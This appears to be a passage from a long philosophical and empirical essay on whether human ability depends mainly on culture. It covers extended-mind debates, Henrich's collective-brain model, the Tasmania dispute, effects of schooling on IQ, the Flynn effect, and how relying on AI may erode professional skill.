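Adams and Aizawa are right that a close connection to a thinking process does not by itself make something part of that process. But their own position depends on a theory of what makes a process cognitive, and they admit that psychology has no well-established one. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy of treating connection as enough. They propose that thinking is spread across a system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it represents.

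Applied to the three kinds of offloading, the two original views give roughly these results:

| | Clark and Chalmers | Adams and Aizawa |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answer (a dosing table) | Could be part of the user's mind if it meets the conditions | A tool, though reading it is cognition |
| Stored method (long division on paper) | The written working is part of the thinking | Only the steps in the pupil's head are cognition |
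| Living expert (an accountant) | Could hold some of the client's beliefs, given enough trust and reliance | The accountant thinks, but this is not the client's thinking |

Clark and Chalmers's fourth condition, that a person must have accepted the information in the past, matters more for culture than for Otto. Otto wrote down things he had already learned and accepted, but a nurse may look up a dose for the first time. If belief requires past acceptance, most of what is in libraries and other people's heads lies outside any one person's mind, even on their account.

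The difference between unaided and equipped ability depends on who worked something out, not on where the mind ends. A pupil who does long division in their head is using equipped ability, because other people invented the method. Someone who consults a notebook of their own discoveries about a puzzle is still relying on what they worked out themselves, although writing itself came from culture.

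### Whether a society can think

If a navigation team can think, perhaps a whole society can, or even the species. Long before anyone discussed extended minds, Herder objected to Kant's talk of the species being educated rather than the individual. He found this unintelligible because a species is only a general concept and exists only in particular people. He argued that one might as well praise the achievements of animality or stoniness.

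Kant, in his *Review of J. G. Herder's Ideas for the philosophy of the history of humanity* (1785), agreed that it would be absurd to say that no horse has horns but the species of horses is horned. A species in that sense can have only the features its members share. Kant, however, used "the human species" to mean the whole endless series of generations. He compared this series to a curve that keeps getting closer to a line. Every generation falls short of the line, but he thought the series as a whole could still reach it. Similarly, the sum ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on is below 1 wherever one stops, although the complete infinite series equals 1.

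This answers Herder's logical objection, since a series can have a property that none of its members has. It does not show that humanity is approaching such a line, though Kant believed so because of his teleology. It also does not settle what matters in history. Martin Bertman explains that Kant gave more weight to the moral progress of humankind than to the character of particular nations.

Kant's reply also leaves open whether a series of generations can think. The sailors on Hutchins's bridge answer one another within minutes, so treating them as one system is at least plausible. Clark and Chalmers require a two-way interaction between a person and whatever extends that person's mind, which is impossible with the dead. The Babylonian scholars who worked on arithmetic, for example, cannot answer a pupil who uses it today. The claim that humanity is a single thinker across the centuries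 is therefore much harder to defend than the same claim about a ship's crew.

The fourth premise does not need either idea. A relay team can run 400 metres although no member runs more than 100, and we don't have to suppose that the team is itself a fifth runner. In the same way, a person today can rely on thinking done by many people over many centuries, even if no group ever had a mind of its own. Herder could accept this, because individuals would still have done all of that thinking.

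## How much of human ability comes from culture

People today can draw on the thinking of many earlier people, but this does not show that most of their abilities depend on it. Researchers cannot observe unaided ability directly, so they rely on indirect evidence from adults stranded in unfamiliar places, children too young to have learned much, populations cut off from their neighbours, and laboratory games that are new to every player.

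### Starving among well-fed people

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich describes European explorers who died in places where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek on their way back from crossing Australia. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers later gathered nardoo themselves and ate it every day, but grew weaker, and Burke and Wills died. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha removed much of the enzyme by preparing the flour with plenty of water, which the explorers did not do. King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived until a search party found him.

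In 1846, Sir John Franklin's two ships got stuck in the ice near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. All 129 men died in a region where Netsilik Inuit raised families. To catch a seal in winter, an Inuit hunter had to find a breathing hole under the snow, notice when the seal came up for air, and strike it with a harpoon whose head would stay in the animal. There was no wood, so the Inuit cooked the seal over a lamp that burned its fat.

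These men were desperate for food, and their intelligence did not save them. Local people evidently knew more than a clever adult could rediscover in a few months. But that is much less than a lifetime, and hunger and illness had weakened the explorers. Even skilled hunters might have struggled to feed Franklin's crews, because so many extra people needed food in one place. The explorers also had plenty of cultural knowledge, though it was unsuited to where they were, so these cases are little evidence of what people can do without culture.

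A case from Greenland avoids some of these problems. In *The cultural niche* (2011), Boyd, Richerson and Henrich describe an epidemic that struck the Polar Inuit in the 1820s and killed many of the older people. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks, bows or fishing spears. They had lived in the Arctic all their lives and needed these things, yet they went about 40 years without reinventing them. They got them back in the 1860s, when other Inuit arrived who still knew how to make them.

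### Geniuses and Butterflies

Henrich uses the metaphor of a "collective brain" for a population whose members learn from one another. He thinks the population's rate of invention depends more on its size and how well connected its members are than on how clever each one is.

He illustrates it with two imaginary tribes. A Genius has one chance in ten of making a certain invention in a lifetime, and a Butterfly has one chance in a thousand. But each Genius has only one friend to learn from, while each Butterfly has ten. Someone whose friend has the invention manages to learn it half the time. If *p* is the chance of inventing it alone and *k* is the number of friends, the share of people who have the invention, *x*, settles where:

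*x* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × [1 − (1 − *x*/2)^*k*]

The part in square brackets is the chance of learning the invention from at least one friend. The equation gives 18% for the Geniuses and 99.9% for the Butterflies, although hardly any Butterfly could have made the invention alone.

The result depends heavily on the Geniuses having so few friends. With three each, 81% of them would have the invention. The invention also takes time to spread among the Butterflies. If each generation learns from the one before, fewer than 1% of them have it in the second generation, and just over half in the fifth. Intelligence still matters in this example, but a small difference in how people are connected can outweigh a large difference in how inventive they are.

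### Toddlers and apes

If human ability comes mostly from culture, then people who have not learned much yet should be unimpressive at everything except learning from others. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre and were used to people. The physical tasks involved keeping track of hidden food, comparing quantities or choosing a tool that would work. The social tasks involved copying a solution, using gestures or working out what someone was trying to do.

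| Correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes and tools | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding other minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |

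Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for taking part in culture, and that most other distinctively human abilities develop through these skills. They expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few abilities that other apes lack.

Nearly half of the children's lead over the chimpanzees on the social tasks comes from learning from a demonstration, which had only three trials. Without it, the lead would shrink from 38 percentage points to 20. Although the two groups tied on the physical tasks overall, chimpanzees were much better at using a stick to pull in a reward (74% succeeded, against 23% of the children), and children were better at telling from a noise where a reward was hidden (85% against 61%). Herrmann and colleagues accept that the distinctive human ability may therefore be a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other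 people's thoughts.

Equal scores may not mean equal ability, either. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012), 18 macaques and baboons did about as well on the tasks as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds. A test that hardly separates a baboon from a chimpanzee may be too coarse to pick up a human advantage in physical reasoning. The children were also toddlers, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Older children would presumably do better, but nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from brain growth and how much from culture.

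The study is good evidence that children are exceptionally good at learning from others before they start school, but much weaker evidence that human reasoning is otherwise not unusual.

### More people to learn from

In 2013 Maxime Derex's team tested whether larger groups are better at keeping and improving what they know. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, the team put 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students watched demonstrations of how to make a virtual arrowhead and a virtual fishing net, which was harder to make but earned more. The students then played 15 rounds, in which they could learn from others in their group.

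Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, report that tools in larger groups were more likely to improve and less likely to get worse. Larger groups were more likely to keep making both kinds of tool, while small groups often lost the ability to make the net. But Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that larger groups did worse.

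Other experiments do not depend on those data. In *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues varied the number of people each learner could learn from. When participants used an unfamiliar image-editing program, their performance improved over ten generations if learners had five teachers, but not if they had one. In a second experiment, the first generation were experts at tying knots, and the skill faded faster over later generations when learners had only one teacher. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi had 80 people solve jigsaw puzzles and found a benefit from larger groups.

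Derex and Mesoudi count five experiments, by four research groups, that support an effect of group size, and mention a couple that count against it. They add that in most of the supporting experiments people could combine ideas from several others, whereas in Henrich's model each learner copies one person. The results therefore support the idea of a collective brain better than they support Henrich's explanation of it.

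Too much contact can slow the growth of knowledge, because people who can all see one another's work tend to settle on the same solution and then have fewer different ideas to combine. In the models that Derex and Mesoudi review, knowledge accumulates fastest when groups have some contact but remain distinct.

### Did Tasmania lose technology?

Henrich developed his formula to explain what happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. He argued that its people then had too few others to learn from, so that over thousands of years they lost skills faster than they improved them.

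Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the history and the model. They accept that the Tasmanians stopped making only one kind of artefact, bone points, probably about 4,000 years ago. To make one, a person breaks a long bone and rubs the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make, so a shortage of skilled teachers does not easily explain why they stopped making bone points.

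Their main objection to the model is that its learners copy the most skilled person in the population, whereas studies of small societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents. They also doubt that people who lose some skill will switch to simpler tools. If an epidemic left a village catching 90 fish a day with its nets instead of 100, the villagers might keep the nets because there were fewer of them to feed, or they might practise more.

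In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied that people learn first from their parents and later from others who are clearly better. The Aka, foragers in central Africa, mostly say they learned from a parent, but boys and young men also learn from great elephant hunters. Henrich and colleagues answered the fishing example with one about bows. If people forget how to make bowstrings, their bows become useless rather than slightly worse.

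Henrich's original paper had also allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best person only a fraction *p* of the time and a parent otherwise, skill changes *p* times as fast, but the population size below which it declines stays the same. This version assumes that children who copy their parents lose no skill on average. If they do lose some, it takes a larger population to maintain the skill. Krist Vaesen had earlier examined the model in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) and found that it largely held up under more cautious assumptions, with some qualifications.

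Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and argued that their theory depends little on a single case. They may be right about that, but the critics have the better argument about Tasmania.

Comparisons of living societies give mixed evidence that larger populations have more complex tools. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one other explanation, and only two supported population size. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of food shortage predicts the complexity of tools better than population density does. But in 40 groups of farmers and herders, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones.

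Vaesen and colleagues point out that larger societies tend to have specialists, who get more practice at one craft, and that this could explain such a link. Henrich and colleagues object to the negative results because a census of one group does not count everyone who shares knowledge with it. Neighbouring bands that often meet may form one large population of learners. This objection is fair, but until researchers measure who learns from whom, supporters of the theory can also use it to dismiss most of the evidence against them.

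The answer also depends on what counts as complex. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, showed that population size matters much less in models of cumulative culture under the economist Herbert Simon's definition of complexity. Vaesen and Houkes (2017), in *Complexity and technological evolution*, think there is too little good evidence to say whether technology generally becomes more complex over generations.

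### One learner against four

An experiment by Derex's own group seems to pose a serious problem for the claim that culture achieves more than individuals can. In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024), 570 students played a computer game in which they combined six basic resources to discover tools, used the tools to make better tools, and eventually carved totem poles for points. Players who inherited a record of the recipe for every successful tool still had to make the tools again before using them.

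Some students played in chains of four, for 25 minutes each, and inherited the record of the person before them. Others played at the same time in groups of two or four and could look at one another's records. A third set played alone in four 25-minute sessions on separate days, and carried their own record over from one session to the next. The rest played alone for one 50-minute session.

The people who played alone on four days did best. After 100 minutes in total, they were about 285 points ahead of the chains, while groups of four did about as well as the chains. By the last session, the returning players needed 3.2 minutes to remake their earlier tools. The fourth person in a chain needed 8.7 minutes, even though there were fewer tools to remake, which left only 65% of the session for new discoveries. The records also left out failed attempts, which the returning players could remember.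 People in groups wasted time trying the same combinations as each other.

Rest also affected how many combinations players tried. Players in the single long session tried 210 combinations in the first half and 176 in the second. Those who returned on another day tried 221 in their second session.

This comes close to testing Kant's conjecture about the long-lived scholar, and in this game he was right. People in the chains also spent more and more time catching up, which fits Mesoudi's simulation.

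Derex and colleagues do not think the result counts against cumulative culture. Giving one person as much time as four people have together removes the limit that culture helps people overcome, and they doubt that any laboratory experiment could test what someone might achieve alone in a lifetime. An invented example shows why the length of a life matters so much. Suppose that 100 people each worked on a technology for 40 years and spent 35% of that time learning what the others had done. Together, they would put 2,600 years into new work. Someone working alone would spend no time catching up but would still need 2,600 years to do the same work.

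The experiment shows that one person can sometimes reach alone a result that a chain of people produced. Culture saves time on a skill that one person could develop in a few years, but it may not make anything possible that was impossible before.

### Biases that generations do not remove

Culture can also reflect the weaknesses of individual minds. Thompson and Griffiths (2021), in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, studied 1,250 people in chains of ten. Most of them briefly saw a virtual arrowhead designed by the previous person, rebuilt it from memory, and then had four practice hunts in which to improve it. The score depended only on the arrowhead's width and length and rose smoothly towards a single best design, so people should have been able to find that design by small steps.

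To find out which shapes come naturally to people, the researchers had 250 of the participants rebuild arrowheads from memory without trying to improve them. These averaged about 103 pixels wide and 108 long. The researchers then placed the best design nearer to this shape for some chains and further away for others. Their model predicts that in the long run a chain will settle at:

average design = μ + *b*(θ\* − μ)

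Here μ is the shape that comes naturally, θ\* is the best shape, and *b* lies between 0 and 1. If the natural width is 103, the best width is 75 and *b* is 0.5, the chain will settle at 89 and stay there however many more people join. A higher *b* brings the chain closer to the best design, and *b* is higher when people pass designs on more accurately or improve them more by themselves.

People averaged 950 points when the best arrowhead design was close to the natural shape and 856 when it was furthest away. The chains stopped improving after about three generations. The loss is only about a tenth of the score, and people who could measure the previous arrowhead would probably lose less. But the experiment casts doubt on the idea that enough generations will correct any individual shortcoming, because passing a design on will not remove a mistake that everyone in the chain makes.

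### The cognitive niche

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual reasoning a much larger role. In *The cognitive niche* (2010), he argues that humans live by working out causes and effects. Animals and plants evolve defences such as speed, shells and poisons, which take many generations to change. A person can think of a trap or a way to remove a poison within a lifetime, before the species can evolve a new defence. People can also teach know-how to others and still use it themselves. Pinker thinks that reasoning, language and cooperation therefore evolved together, each making the others more useful.

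Tracking illustrates this view. A hunter who follows a wounded antelope has to use prints, broken grass and the time of day to infer where it has gone. Other hunters can teach the signs, but no set of instructions covers every hunt.

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich wrote *The cultural niche* partly in response. They think individuals are not nearly clever enough to work out everything they need in a place like the Arctic, and that people often follow useful practices without understanding them. The wheel and slider experiments in the last section gave both sides some support.

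Inventions often take both reasoning and borrowing. Henrich and colleagues describe the Khanty of Siberia, whose traditional sledges were too weak to be pulled by snowmobiles. One man built a stronger sledge by borrowing features from Russian horse-drawn sledges, and other Khanty communities began to copy it. He had to recognize that the borrowed features would solve the problem, but he did not have to invent them or the sledge itself.

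Pinker's view is therefore less of an objection to the fourth premise than it seems. Even if every useful technique began with someone's good reasoning, the person who uses it now is usually not the one who worked it out. His view matters more to the fifth premise, because people who reason well can presumably reinvent more for themselves, though the case of the Polar Inuit suggests that this ability is limited.

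### Bees, chimpanzees and open-ended culture

Until recently, many researchers thought that only humans could learn from others what they could not work out alone. In 2024 Bridges and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature* in which bumblebees were given a box with two tabs. They had to push the first tab out of the way before they could push the second and reach sugar solution. Bees that had the box for up to 24 days never solved it. The researchers trained a few demonstrators by adding a temporary reward for the first step. Five of 15 other bees then learned the whole sequence from a demonstrator, without getting a reward for the first step.

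In the same year, van Leeuwen and colleagues reported a similar result for chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts, the chimpanzees had to fetch a wooden ball, hold a drawer open, put the ball in and close the drawer. None of 66 chimpanzees managed this in three months. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned to do it.

In both studies humans supplied the invention, and the animals learned one skill without improving it. There is also evidence from the wild. Gunasekaram and colleagues (2024) compared chimpanzee populations across Africa and found that those that use sets of several tools tend to be genetically linked. They suggest that females who moved between groups brought techniques with them, which would be a small version of the collective brain.

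*What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) separates a core form of cumulative culture, which may exist in other species, from an extended form that researchers have seen only in humans. Morgan and Feldman (2024) go further and propose that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended. Homing pigeons, for example, can improve a route over several generations, but once the route is nearly straight there is little left to improve. Humans can use one invention to make another and then set goals that nobody had before. Morgan and Feldman attribute this to an ability to plan and describe long sequences of steps within steps.

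If they are right, culture cannot be the only difference between humans and other animals. Bees and chimpanzees also learn from one another, so something about human minds must explain why human culture keeps growing. MacLean (2016) makes a related distinction between how cumulative culture has changed what humans can do collectively and how humans became so cultural in the first place. A good answer to one question may not answer the other.

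### Dividing the credit between brain and culture

Splitting human ability into a share from culture and a share from the brain, such as 90% and 10%, has no definite meaning when each needs the other. Suppose that ability is the brain's capacity multiplied by the culture available to it, and that both start at 1. If capacity rises to 4 and culture to 25, ability rises from 1 to 100. If the brain improves first, it adds 3 points and culture adds the other 96. If culture improves first, it adds 24 points and the brain adds the other 75. The brain's share of the gain is therefore 3% or 76%, depending on the order, although the start and the end are the same.

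Neither the human brain nor human culture developed fully before the other. They may have grown together over a very long time, as the cultural brain hypothesis proposes, and archaeologists have trouble separating their effects. Stone tools began to change much faster after people stopped making Acheulean handaxes, between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago. *The Acheulean handaxe* discusses the idea that a better brain caused this. An improvement in the brain about 100,000 years ago could explain why signs of modern behaviour appeared in Africa by 90,000 to 70,000 years ago, but not why they disappeared and later came back. Larger populations are not an easy explanation either. Vaesen and colleagues cite genetic estimates that African populations were shrinking between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago.

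Researchers can attribute a particular difference in ability mainly to biology or to culture if the other is held fairly constant. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a young chimpanzee called Gua into their home and raised her beside their baby son for nine months. Gua learned to use a spoon and respond to instructions, but she did not learn to speak. She and the boy had much the same surroundings, so the difference in speech was due mainly to their biology. A modern engineer and a stonemason of 2,000 years ago had very similar brains at birth, so culture must explain nearly all of the difference in what they can build.

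The fourth and fifth premises concern this second kind of difference. They compare a person's equipped ability with the same person's unaided ability, so the brain is the same in both cases. The difference seems to be large for kayaks, seal hunting and nardoo, and is probably small for picking fruit. No one has measured it across the whole range of human skills, and measuring it for some skills would not give a figure for human ability as a whole.

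## Whether culture limits or enlarges the individual mind

Culture could widen the gap between equipped and unaided ability either by adding to what people can do with its help or by reducing what they could do without it. The fifth premise, that unaided ability is small compared with equipped ability, would hold in both cases, but culture would limit people only in the second.

### Ways of thinking that people learn

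In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, the psychologist Heyes argues that culture adds new ways of thinking, which she calls cognitive gadgets, as well as knowledge and tools. Her clearest example is reading. Skilled readers have brain mechanisms specialised for turning print into words. But people have been writing for only five or six thousand years, too short a time for such mechanisms to evolve genetically, so every child has to build them while learning to read.

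Learning to read also eases one of the limits that Griffiths described, because it lets a person receive other people's knowledge faster. By Zheng and Meister's figures, people take in English at least twice as fast by reading as by listening.

Heyes makes the same claim about imitation, language and the ability to work out what other people are thinking. She believes that genes supply only a "starter kit", much like a chimpanzee's except that people are more tolerant of one another, have a greater general capacity to learn, and pay special attention to faces and voices from birth. Newborns, for instance, follow three dark blobs for longer when they are arranged like a face than when that arrangement is upside down.

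Many psychologists have thought that imitation must be innate, because it seems hard to turn the sight of an action into the right movements. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature* describes Heyes's alternative, in which children connect sights with movements by ordinary association. A baby who watches its own hand opening can link the sight to the movement. It can't see its own smile, but an adult who smiles back shows it what a smile looks like. The child can later copy a new action by stringing familiar movements together.

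Heyes tests whether an ability is a gadget by asking if a child's surroundings contain enough information for the child to learn it. If they don't, genes must supply the rest. Reading easily passes this test, but imitation and understanding other minds are much more disputed. Critics accuse Heyes of choosing her evidence selectively, especially from twin studies and comparisons between cultures.

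If she is right, the explorers who starved at Cooper Creek had even more help from culture than they seemed to, because they kept the ways of thinking they had learned as children. The toddlers who beat chimpanzees at learning from a demonstration may also have learned how to imitate by the age of two and a half. However, the more of the mind we credit to culture, the closer the fifth premise comes to being true by definition, since hardly anyone would expect much of an adult who had never learned a language. A more informative question is what an adult with language and ordinary ways of thinking could work out without being taught the particular skill.

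### What a year of school adds

People who spend longer in education score higher on intelligence tests, but people with high scores also tend to stay in education longer. To separate the two effects, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 results from studies of 615,812 people. Some studies tested people in youth and again much later, and compared those with the same early score but different amounts of education. Others used reforms that made pupils stay at school longer. The rest used the cutoff date for starting school, which puts children of nearly the same age a year apart in schooling.

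| How the studies isolated the effect of schooling | People | Average age at final test | IQ points per extra year | Corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same earlier test score | 51,645 | 63 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Longer compulsory schooling | 456,963 | 48 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Cutoff date for starting school | 107,204 | 10 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

IQ tests are scaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so even the smallest of these effects could add up over several years. Norway provides one of the best natural experiments because its government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, but local areas made the change at different times. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports that each extra year added an average of 3.7 points among more than 100,000 men, who took the test at 19 when they entered military service.

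The estimate of 5.2 points needs the most caution. Twelve years at that rate would add 62 points, more than four standard deviations, which is hardly believable. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies that had followed the children in the cutoff comparisons into adulthood, and they don't know whether the gains from successive years add up. The effect was also larger on tests of material that schools teach, such as reading and arithmetic (6.2 points), than on other tests (3.8).

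The studies that compare people with the same earlier score have a different problem, which *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* examines for higher education. A single test measures ability with some error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that future university students have a true average of 110 and everyone else 100, and that the test has a reliability of 0.8 within each group. The best estimate of a person's true ability is then:

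true ability = group average + 0.8 × (test score − group average)

For two people who both score 105, this gives 106 for the future student and 104 for the other, so the student is two points ahead before university begins. A researcher who treated the two as equal would wrongly credit a three-year degree with about 0.7 points a year. This error could account for much of an effect of 1.2 points, but it doesn't affect the studies of school reforms, which don't rely on an earlier test.

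Schooling therefore seems to raise test scores by perhaps one to four points a year. Researchers know less about what improves. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that pupils may learn better strategies and become more skilled at taking tests, or that mental stimulation may change the brain. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell whether education had improved general ability or only particular skills, because nearly all the studies reported results for separate tests. Either way, the gain counts as equipped ability, because pupils would not have made it without their teachers.

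### A century of rising scores

Whole populations have improved at these tests too. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, put the rise at about three points per decade over at least the twentieth century. Psychologists call it the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Later generations do better on the same test, and people who take both an old test and a new one score lower on the new one, because its publisher has set the average score of a more recent population to 100.

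*Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports a worldwide gain of about 30 IQ points between 1909 and 2013. Taken at face value, this means the average person of 1909 would score about 70 by the standards of 2013, close to the usual cutoff for intellectual disability. Since people in 1909 plainly managed their lives, the scores can't measure the same fixed capacity in every period.

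Some researchers call the gains "hollow" because they think people have improved at particular kinds of test and not in general ability. Psychologists use *g* for the general factor that helps to explain why people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. If only *g* had risen, each kind of test should have gained in proportion to how strongly it reflects *g*. Giangrande and colleagues checked this with 1,187 twins in Louisville, Kentucky, who took tests between the ages of 7 and 15 from 1957 to 1999. In simplified form, their model of a child's score *Y* on one part of the test is:

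*Y* = λ*F* + α*B* + ρ*V* + *e*

Here *F* is the child's general ability and λ is how strongly this part of the test reflects it. *B* is the date of birth, *V* is the version of the test and *e* is everything else. In the model, *F* can rise over the generations. If the whole Flynn effect works through general ability, α and ρ should be zero, but they were not zero for every part of the test. Scores on tasks with pictures, blocks and puzzles rose more than the children's general ability would predict, and scores on verbal tasks rose less.

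This shows that the gains are uneven, but they can still be real. Some researchers think better conditions have allowed people to specialise, so their abilities have become less alike. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the links between abilities weakened, which would fit this explanation. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* mentions gains in abstract reasoning alongside losses in rote calculation. This is roughly what we would expect if people had spent longer at school and used calculators for arithmetic, though it doesn't prove that calculators caused the losses.

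Genetic change is much too slow to explain the rise, so the environment must be responsible. But the environment includes food and medicine as well as lessons, and better-fed children might reason better even without more teaching. The Flynn effect is therefore weaker evidence for the influence of culture than the school reforms are. It has also stopped or reversed in some places. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a review that found falling scores in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012, too early for reliance on chatbots to be the cause.

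### What learners give up

The time people spend learning what others know is time they can't spend inventing. In Mesoudi's simulation of the burden of knowledge, people at the limit spend nearly all their effort copying 198 items. Someone who spent the same effort only on discovery could make just 100 attempts, and so could never know more than 100 items. Culture limits how much each person adds, because learning it takes nearly all their time, but it doesn't limit how much each person can do, since it about doubles what they know.

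Copying may also narrow what people try. *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?* describes experiments in which infants saw an adult tap a box before opening it. The infants were ready to copy the tap even though it had no effect on the box. Adults are biased towards copying the majority and people with prestige.

These habits look foolish in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows which step is useless. They make more sense for someone preparing nardoo, who can't see why the flour needs so much water and may not fall ill until weeks after leaving the water out. The drawback is mainly for the group. If everyone copies the same method, each person may do well, but nobody finds out whether another method would have been better.

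Writers who use AI seem to face a similar trade-off. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which some people could use generative AI to help write stories. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative, but these stories were also about 10% less diverse. The writers had drawn on the same source, much as people do when they can all see one another's work, so their stories could become more alike without the writers becoming less imaginative.

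### Skills that people hand over

People who leave a task to a tool or an expert get less practice at it. Brookings argues that AI has made this a serious problem for professional work. Today's senior lawyers, doctors and analysts learned to judge difficult cases by working through many of them without help, making mistakes and being corrected. They can use AI well because they know what to ask and can often tell when an answer is wrong. Newcomers can use AI to skip that practice. A junior analyst's memo may look the same with or without AI, but Brookings thinks that only the analyst who struggled through it alone is on the way to becoming an expert.

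Some of the evidence that Brookings cites consists of measured effects:

- Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,000 customer service agents. AI raised the productivity of novices and less skilled workers by 34% and hardly affected the most experienced.
- Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI made management consultants faster and better at suitable tasks. On a task that the AI could not solve, consultants who used it did about 19 percentage points worse.
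- Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a relative fall of about 16% in the employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady.

None of these figures measures lost skill. The consultants did badly because they trusted wrong answers, which can happen on the first day of using a tool. To show that skills had decayed, researchers would have to take the AI away and compare people who had relied on it for a long time with similar people who had not. Brookings reports no such comparison. It forecasts that the experts of the 2040s will have poorer judgment and that the productivity gains will fade as today's experts retire.

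The forecast has a plausible mechanism, since people learn a great deal from practice and firms that hire fewer juniors give fewer people the chance to practise. AI could instead work as a patient tutor that gives hints and leaves the thinking to the student. The Brookings author, a university professor, accepts this in principle but sees students mostly asking for answers. That is one teacher's observation, and it may not hold for students preparing for an exam they must sit without help.

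Skipping practice isn't always a loss, either. As Tabarrok pointed out, biologists can use electron microscopes that they could never build. But skipping practice is a loss if that practice also teaches people to notice when the tool is wrong. A microscope rarely produces a convincing image of something that isn't there, whereas the AI in the consultants' experiment gave confident wrong answers.

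An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that workers used to get 80% of cases right by themselves. With AI they get 95% right, but after years of relying on it they would manage only 60% alone. If the AI can't handle a share *q* of the cases, and the workers notice this and fall back on their own judgment, their overall accuracy is:

accuracy = 95% × (1 − *q*) + 60% × *q*

They do better than before as long as *q* is below 43%. If they don't notice, and get only 40% of those cases right because they follow bad advice, they do better only if *q* is below 27%. So people can lose a lot of skill and still do better work overall, provided that the tool seldom fails. AI systems have improved a lot since the consultants' experiment, which makes failures rarer but also gives people less practice at catching them. An average also doesn't show which cases go wrong, and the unusual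 ones may be the most serious.

### Have shared knowledge and smaller brains gone together?

A much bolder claim is that relying on other people has made human brains shrink. DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, collected 985 skull measurements covering the last ten million years. They fitted a line whose slope could change at certain dates, and found that brain size began to rise much faster about 2.1 million years ago and began to fall only about 3,000 years ago. The slope implies a loss of roughly 11% since then.

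DeSilva and colleagues suggested that people needed less brain tissue once they could store information outside their heads, specialise and make decisions as a group. Since brains use a lot of energy, natural selection might have favoured smaller ones. They compared human groups with ant colonies, which solve problems that no single ant could. But the evidence from ants is mixed. *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* notes that among some ants, species with larger colonies have workers with relatively larger brains.

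Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, found serious weaknesses in the data. Only 23 skulls came from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, the period that matters most, and they came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China. More than half of all the skulls were from the last 100 years. These included 165 from Australian hunter-gatherers, which are poor evidence of how farming and complex societies affect the brain. When Villmoare and Grabowski used only modern humans and averaged the skulls within each century, they found no change in brain size 3,000 years ago and no overall decline.

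DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023) replied in *Human brains have shrunk* that this averaging gives a single skull from one century as much weight as hundreds from another. They replaced some of the disputed skulls, added others from the period with few skulls, and again found that brains had shrunk by 100 to 150 cubic centimetres. They also listed 19 earlier studies that had reported a decrease since the last ice age.

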